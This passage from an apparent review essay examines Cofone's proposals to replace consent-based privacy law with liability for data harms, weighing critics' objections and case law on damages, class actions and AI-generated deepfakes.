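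*Popa v. Microsoft* (2025) is a better test of the theory. Microsoft's software recorded a woman's clicks and mouse movements while she browsed a pet-supplies website, and a federal appeals court rejected her claim. The company did collect accurate information about her, but the information was so ordinary that her claim might fail at Cofone's second step. According to *No Harm, No Court* (2026), she might not receive compensation under British or European law either.

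### Inferences that help people

Nikita Aggarwal, who studies consumer finance, objects that inferences can increase people's autonomy. Many Americans have too little credit history for lenders to assess them. If a lender can infer from other data that one of them is likely to repay, she may get a loan to study or buy a home. Aggarwal reads Cofone as treating the inference itself as a harm. On that view, a law meant to protect the borrower's autonomy would prevent her from getting the loan.

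Cofone replies that it would be "bad law and bad policy" to call all data processing harmful. This answers the objection as Aggarwal puts it, because a privacy loss that helps the borrower need not be a harm. But lenders will also use the same model to identify other applicants as bad risks and charge them more, and nobody knows beforehand who they will be. In his reply, Cofone also criticises the use of algorithms to charge people more for necessary products, including financial ones, because they seem to need them badly. However, lenders have always charged more for higher risk, and the riskiest borrowers are often the neediest. Cofone gives no rule for telling exploitation from ordinary lending when lenders use one model for both, so he leaves this part of Aggarwal's objection unanswered.

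### What the person wanted

Guggenberger, who defends consent as a form of permission, doubts that courts can always identify a harm without asking what the person wanted. The law can treat losing an arm in a car accident as a harm without asking, because nobody expresses their identity that way. But some people do express their identity by sharing intimate photographs or talking about their sexuality, and the same photograph may be a proud statement for one person and humiliating for another.

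Cofone disagrees, and proposes an objective standard under which a court would ask how a reasonable person in that position would be affected, without examining individual preferences. This works well for Grindr. Some users may not have minded who knew their HIV status, but a court can still find that a reasonable user of a dating app does not expect it to share that information with its software suppliers.

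It works less well for a single photograph, since a court can hardly ignore whether the woman in it posted it herself. Cofone's own test considers how information was shared, including whether she gave permission. Zeide's comparison with battery supports this, because consent is usually what separates battery from a handshake or an operation. Guggenberger's objection therefore holds for intimate information that people sometimes choose to share. It weakens Cofone's argument only a little, since he already accepts that meaningful consent matters.

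An objective standard also depends on what people regard as reasonable, which can change. *Privacy Nicks* (2024) argues that people get used to being watched, so rules based on social norms protect them less as surveillance spreads. Cofone can resist this by appealing to the values behind privacy, but judges will still need some idea of what those values require. Scassa (2026), in *Intrusion upon Seclusion, Gender, and the Privacy Fallacy*, warns that courts may perpetuate discrimination if privacy torts are not updated to reflect the social contexts in which people expect privacy.

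### Schools and public bodies

Zeide finds Cofone's commercial examples straightforward and asks about harder ones. Many schools monitor what pupils read and write online to prevent violence and self-harm. Brookings' *As surveillance grows, student privacy protections lag* cites a survey in which 88% of teachers said their school used monitoring software. Monitoring may save a life, but it may also stop a teenager from looking up a question about sexuality or depression. Cofone's test identifies both concerns but does not determine which should prevail.

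Cofone anticipates the complaint that his standard is vague by pointing out that courts already decide what is "reasonable" or "highly offensive". Zeide answers that his proposal requires more than applying a standard to facts, because judges would have to choose between contested values. In his reply, Cofone quotes this point and accepts it. Judges already make such choices elsewhere, for example when they weigh privacy against press freedom, so having to make them is a drawback of his proposal but does not make it impossible, though he offers judges little guidance on how to choose.

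A separate difficulty with exploitation is that, as Zeide (2026) observes in *Recognizing Privacy Harm*, schools and health care institutions often watch people to protect them and not for profit. Cofone does not answer this directly, but his reply describes exploitation as using people for "self-serving ends", of which profit is only one. That could cover a public agency that collects data to make itself look good, or companies that sell monitoring software to schools, if they use pupils' data for their own purposes. It does not cover a school that sincerely wants to prevent suicides but reads far too much. The objection still stands, because those pupils may lose just as much as if a company had monitored them for profit. Cofone could say that his book is about the private sector, but that sector includes charities and non-profit hospitals.

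### Whose values

Solow-Niederman (2024), in *Taking Power Seriously*, argues that these choices are political and that Cofone's proposals depend on value judgments "left unacknowledged in the text". One of her examples is whether children need privacy from their parents or parents need to protect their children's privacy from others. Procedural rules can win bipartisan support in the United States partly because they leave such questions open. Legislators who ban harmful practices have to answer them, as do judges who decide whether a loss was justified.

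Her criticism also limits the advantage Cofone claims for staying neutral among theories of privacy. People who hold different theories may all support protecting privacy but disagree about how serious a particular loss is. A judge who thinks of privacy as control over information may condemn Google's estimate of the traveller's budget, while one who thinks of it as intimacy may see little wrong with it.

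Cofone agrees that substantive protection requires normative decisions. He hopes that treating privacy as a foundational social value, important to autonomy, democracy, intimacy and equality, will ground those decisions and perhaps bridge some political divides. This is optimistic, since people who accept all four values can still rank them differently. The objection still stands, and Cofone largely concedes it. He also accepts that liability gives courts some of the power to make these decisions, which he says could have significant drawbacks in some political settings.

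## Liability for harm in place of consent

In the book's last two chapters, Cofone argues that a company should pay for the harm it causes by using data, even if it broke no rule. In *Why AI Harm Escapes Accountability in the New Information Economy*, he compares this with driving. A motorist who keeps to the speed limit and has working headlights may still owe compensation to someone he injures.

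### What companies would pay for

Companies would pay for consequential harms such as fraud and discrimination, including the distress these cause. According to Pasquale, Cofone considers whether companies should be liable only for negligence or strictly liable, meaning liable even without fault. Suppose thieves steal Social Security numbers from a data broker that took reasonable care to protect them. The broker would owe the victims nothing under a negligence rule, but under strict liability it would pay for the resulting fraud, which gives it a reason to consider whether it needs to keep the numbers at all. Strict liability suits Cofone's aims better, since he wants companies to bear the risks they create, though in his driving comparison he describes liability for negligence.

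Companies would also have a duty not to exploit people through their information, and a victim could enforce it without showing a tangible injury. In the book's introduction, Cofone says companies exploit people by misusing their data for financial gain and by profiting from data without keeping them safe. This duty differs from strict liability because exploitation, as he defines it, involves disregard for the people harmed. The duty would make data breach cases easier to prove. Someone whose identity is stolen often cannot show which of several leaks gave the thief her details, but if the exposure is itself a harm, she does not need to trace the fraud to a particular leak.

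Cofone's proposal would make some companies liable for harm that other people carry out. Clara Sorrenti received death threats and had armed police sent to her home after users of Kiwi Farms, a forum that targets trans people, pooled information about her. When she fled to a hotel, they identified it by comparing the bedsheets in a photograph she had taken with pictures online. Cofone notes that harassment is legally defined as repeated contact, so a platform can coordinate many people who each contact the victim once without any of them meeting the legal definition. He wants the law to hold the companies that run such platforms responsible, as well as the individual users. In the United States this would need a further reform, because federal law largely shields websites from liability for what their users post.

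In the book's seventh chapter, *Privacy as Corporate Accountability* (2023), Cofone ties the amount of damages to the victim's harm. Neither how badly the company behaved nor what it could have foreseen would affect the amount.

### Who could sue

Cofone would add a private right of action to privacy statutes so that individuals could sue without waiting for a regulator. They could also sue under data security laws or privacy torts. Under HIPAA, the health privacy statute, regulators can fine a hospital but patients cannot claim damages. The GDPR lets people claim damages, though Cofone observes that public authorities still do most of the enforcement.

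He also wants people to keep the right to sue even if a company's terms of service waive it. American states could not guarantee this on their own. Many companies' terms require private arbitration and forbid class actions, and in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011) the Supreme Court held that federal arbitration law overrides a state rule against such terms.

Few people would sue over a few hundred dollars, so Cofone relies on class actions, which settle a whole group's claims in one case. Courts usually allow these only if the members' claims have enough in common, which is hard to show if each member must prove her own distress. An objective standard of harm would let all members rely on the same evidence. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), a British consumer advocate sued on behalf of more than 4 million iPhone users whom Google had allegedly tracked without their consent. He suggested damages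 of £750 each, or about £3 billion in total. The UK Supreme Court stopped the case because the statute then in force required proof that each person had suffered damage or distress.

### Bans and standards

Alongside lawsuits, Cofone calls in chapter 5 for bans on high-risk practices, which would apply even if users agreed to them. A company that broke a ban could face a fine, damages or both. Elsewhere he prefers broad standards to detailed rules. One such standard is data minimisation, under which a company must consider the alternatives and choose the one that needs the least data. For example, a shop that checks customers' ages could record that someone is over 18 without storing her date of birth. Another standard is privacy by design, which is already a duty under the GDPR.

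Cofone also considers his proposal compatible with information fiduciaries, Jack Balkin's idea that companies holding people's data should owe them loyalty and care, as doctors and lawyers do. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that directors already owe loyalty to shareholders, who may profit from what harms users. Cofone accepts that the critics have a point, but liability avoids this particular conflict by making it expensive to harm users, which can give shareholders a financial reason to prevent the harm.

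Readers disagree about how much regulation matters to the book. Skinner-Thompson, in his Jotwell review, praises Cofone's case for "command-and-control regulation", in which the government decides what companies may do with data. In *Can Private Law Protect Privacy in Today's Economy?*, Bietti (2024) thinks Cofone dismisses rules set in advance and prefers lawsuits after harm occurs. She wants bolder rules, such as bans on behavioural advertising or police use of facial recognition.

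Skinner-Thompson's reading is closer to what the book proposes. Cofone says in the introduction that regulation should complement liability by addressing systemic risks. Kaminski (2024), in *Data Protection*, quotes him as wanting to "combine substantive prohibitions aimed at reducing risk and liability when risk materializes". But Bietti has a point about emphasis, because Cofone puts liability at the centre of his system and gives it two chapters, while his bans are vague enough that Pasquale has to guess which practices they would cover. "Command-and-control" is also a strong term for standards that regulators and courts would have to interpret case by case.

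### What courts can do

Bietti's other objections apply even if the book contains plenty of regulation. She argues that standards such as data minimisation and loyalty leave too much to judges, who would have to decide, for example, whether Google breaks them by not letting users opt out of tracking. Judges are not experts in technology and cannot easily see what happens inside a company. She suggests a well-funded regulator that can investigate. Lawsuits are also slow and costly, so the people who know least about the law may get no remedy.

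A Canadian case somewhat supports her doubts about judges. Three hospital employees in Ontario improperly accessed the records of women who had given birth between 2009 and 2014. One of them sold education savings plans and used the women's contact details, according to Hicks Morley's *Appellate Court Denies Certification of Class Actions Claiming Intrusion Upon Seclusion* (2023). The women sued for intrusion upon seclusion, a tort that covers deliberate or reckless invasions of private affairs that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. The courts refused to let their class actions proceed.

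Scassa argues that the courts played down the intrusion because they assumed that women commonly share news of a birth. She sees this as an example of the privacy fallacy, made worse by gendered ideas about which information deserves protection. A woman may well tell her friends about her baby without wanting a salesman to find out from her hospital file. The case looks strong under Cofone's test, since the employee abused a position of trust for private gain. But the same courts would apply his test, and they could again assume that a reasonable woman wouldn't mind.

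In 2026 an Alberta court recognised the tort of intrusion upon seclusion in a case about an invasion of privacy in a workplace bathroom. Clyde & Co's *Alberta Recognizes Intrusion upon Seclusion and Aligns with Ontario* (2026) points out that Alberta's test refers to a reasonable person "in the position of the plaintiff", words missing from Ontario's. This wording might help claimants like the women in Scassa's case, if judges give real weight to their position. It would not help most victims of data breaches. In 2022 Ontario's Court of Appeal held that a company does not commit this tort when hackers break into its database, because it is the hackers who intrude. Cofone's duty would cover such a company if it had profited from the data without protecting them, so creating that duty in Ontario would probably require a statute.

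Bietti's last objection is that damages leave surveillance in place. If Google compensates its users for tracking them, it can still track them the next day. She thinks the best answer is deterrence, since repeated awards might eventually make tracking unprofitable. But damages that equal the harm will deter too little if most victims never claim. If people sue over one harm in ten, the company pays for only a tenth of the damage it does. Many victims will not even know they have a claim, which Zeide observes is true of people when an algorithm never shows them an opportunity.

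Cofone replies that rules set in advance are "essential to complement" liability, especially in high-risk areas such as automated hiring, where a biased system can slowly narrow a group's opportunities. Regulators could audit facial recognition for racial bias before anyone uses it. Because they cannot foresee every harm, a company that breached data minimisation or privacy by design could be liable for harms that no regulator anticipated.

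This answers the charge that Cofone has no use for regulation, but it only partly answers the objection about surveillance. He agrees with Bietti that high-risk practices should be banned, but doesn't say whether behavioural advertising is one of them. He also recommends regular impact assessments for algorithms, which resemble the procedural rules he criticises in the book. The assessments would do more than those rules only if regulators used them to demand changes, as he proposes.

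### Putting a price on privacy

In 2017 the American health insurer Aetna mailed letters in envelopes with clear windows that let other people see that the recipients had been taking HIV drugs. Aetna settled for $17 million. The lawyers set aside at least $12 million for payments of at least $500 to an estimated 11,875 people, and those who had suffered additional financial or emotional distress could claim up to $20,000.

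Pasquale thinks $500 is sensible for someone the letter did not affect, because the payment still deters misconduct. He thinks $20,000 is too little for someone who was disowned by their family or fired, whose loss might be $1 million or more. If one recipient in a thousand suffered that badly, those 12 people alone would have lost about $12 million. He asks when members of a class should share a settlement equally and when those with worse injuries should get more.

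Cofone suggests two ways to set damages for privacy harm. Courts in continental Europe could treat the harm as an affront to dignity and award what they give for similar affronts. He cites the European Court of Human Rights, which awarded an average of €16,000 per person in about two-thirds of the cases where it found that a state had violated privacy. Common law courts could instead award what they would give a reasonable person for emotional distress, which in some places has reached $100,000. Neither method requires victims to prove how upset they were.

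The sums become very large when many people are affected. The totals below are illustrative and assume that everyone receives the same amount.

| Award per person | 11,875 people (as in the Aetna case) | 1 million people |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | $5.9 million | $500 million |
| €16,000 | €190 million | €16 billion |
| $100,000 | $1.2 billion | $100 billion |

Few companies could pay €16 billion for a single leak. The European average also comes from people who won a case against a government, so it is a poor guide to what an app user loses when the app sells her location. Courts would have to award much less for minor wrongs, and Cofone's two categories are little help in deciding how much less.

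Legislators could cap damages, but a cap per person may not be enough. When Ontario's Court of Appeal recognised intrusion upon seclusion in 2012, it limited awards to C$20,000 for victims who had lost no money. For a million people, that would still allow C$20 billion. A cap on total damages, perhaps set as a share of turnover, would protect a company from ruin, but once the company reached the cap, harming more people would cost it nothing extra. Fines avoid part of the problem because, as Cofone notes, a regulator can punish a company without working out what each victim lost.

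The EU's Court of Justice has moved some way towards Cofone's position. In *Österreichische Post* (2023), a man sued after Austria's postal service inferred that he probably favoured a particular political party. The court held that claimants must show actual damage, not just a breach of the GDPR, but, as *Compensation for non-material damage under Article 82 GDPR* explains, the damage need not be serious. In a case about a cyberattack on Bulgaria's tax agency, described in Inside Privacy's *Rounding Up Five Recent CJEU Cases on GDPR Compensation*, the court accepted that fear of future misuse can count as damage. It later added that a brief loss of control over data can count, though merely alleging fear is not enough, according to Ropes & Gray's *This week in data cyber tech*. Cofone would go further and require neither a breach of the GDPR nor proof of the claimant's own distress. The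 sums he cites are also far higher than some recent awards. In *Bindl v Commission* (2025), the EU's General Court awarded a man €400 because a European Commission website caused his IP address to be sent to the United States.

### Who enforces the rule

Kaminski agrees with most of Cofone's case for liability, but argues that the institutions interpreting and enforcing a law may matter as much as its content. Cofone prefers the EU's AI Act to the GDPR in some respects because it bans certain practices and organises its other rules by risk. Kaminski points out that the GDPR, though heavily procedural, is backed by the Court of Justice, which can rely on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and has interpreted data protection broadly. In 2014, for example, the court required Google to remove certain search results on request, although the directive then in force did not mention search engines.

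The AI Act does not give individuals a right to sue. Kaminski adds that its regulators have little experience of AI systems and that it leaves much of the detail for high-risk systems to standards bodies. A determined court can get real protection out of procedural rules, which weakens Cofone's contrast between substantive and procedural law. But the Act's limits strengthen his case for private lawsuits, which can reveal what companies do even when regulators have grown too close to them. A right to sue will achieve less, though, before a court that is sceptical of intangible harm, as the US Supreme Court was in the TransUnion case.

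### Harms from AI

Cofone has since extended his argument from privacy to AI. In a comparison with driving published in 2025, he questions advance bans on AI and concludes that responsibility should cover the use of a model as well as its development. He thinks the AI Act defines high risk too narrowly but may still allow companies to be held responsible for harm they cause while complying with it.

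Cofone's position is far from current law, as European product law shows. A revised directive extends strict liability to software, including AI, for products sold from 9 December 2026. It covers injuries, damaged property and lost data, but not invasions of privacy or discrimination on their own.

One of Cofone's examples is a teenage girl in New Jersey whose classmate used AI to make explicit images of her. Cofone's definition of privacy loss fits her case as badly as it fits TransUnion's false alerts, since the images are fake. The duty not to exploit people through their information fits better, at least if the company behind the tool profited from turning her real photographs into something degrading.

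*Grok, Deepfakes, and the Collapse of the Content/Capability Distinction*, an article Just Security lists under Cofone's name, discusses the use of Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, to generate sexualised images of real people, including minors. The article argues that deleting the images afterwards doesn't address the cause, and that regulators should restrict what the model can generate, much as they would deal with a defective product. Blocking the feature in some countries does little, because someone elsewhere can make an image of a British woman and send it to Britain within minutes.

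This puts more weight on prevention than the book does and brings Cofone closer to Bietti's position. The article attributes the regulators' quick response to existing agreement that such images are harmful. There is no similar agreement about many of the inferences that concern Cofone, such as a lender's estimate of how badly someone needs a loan.
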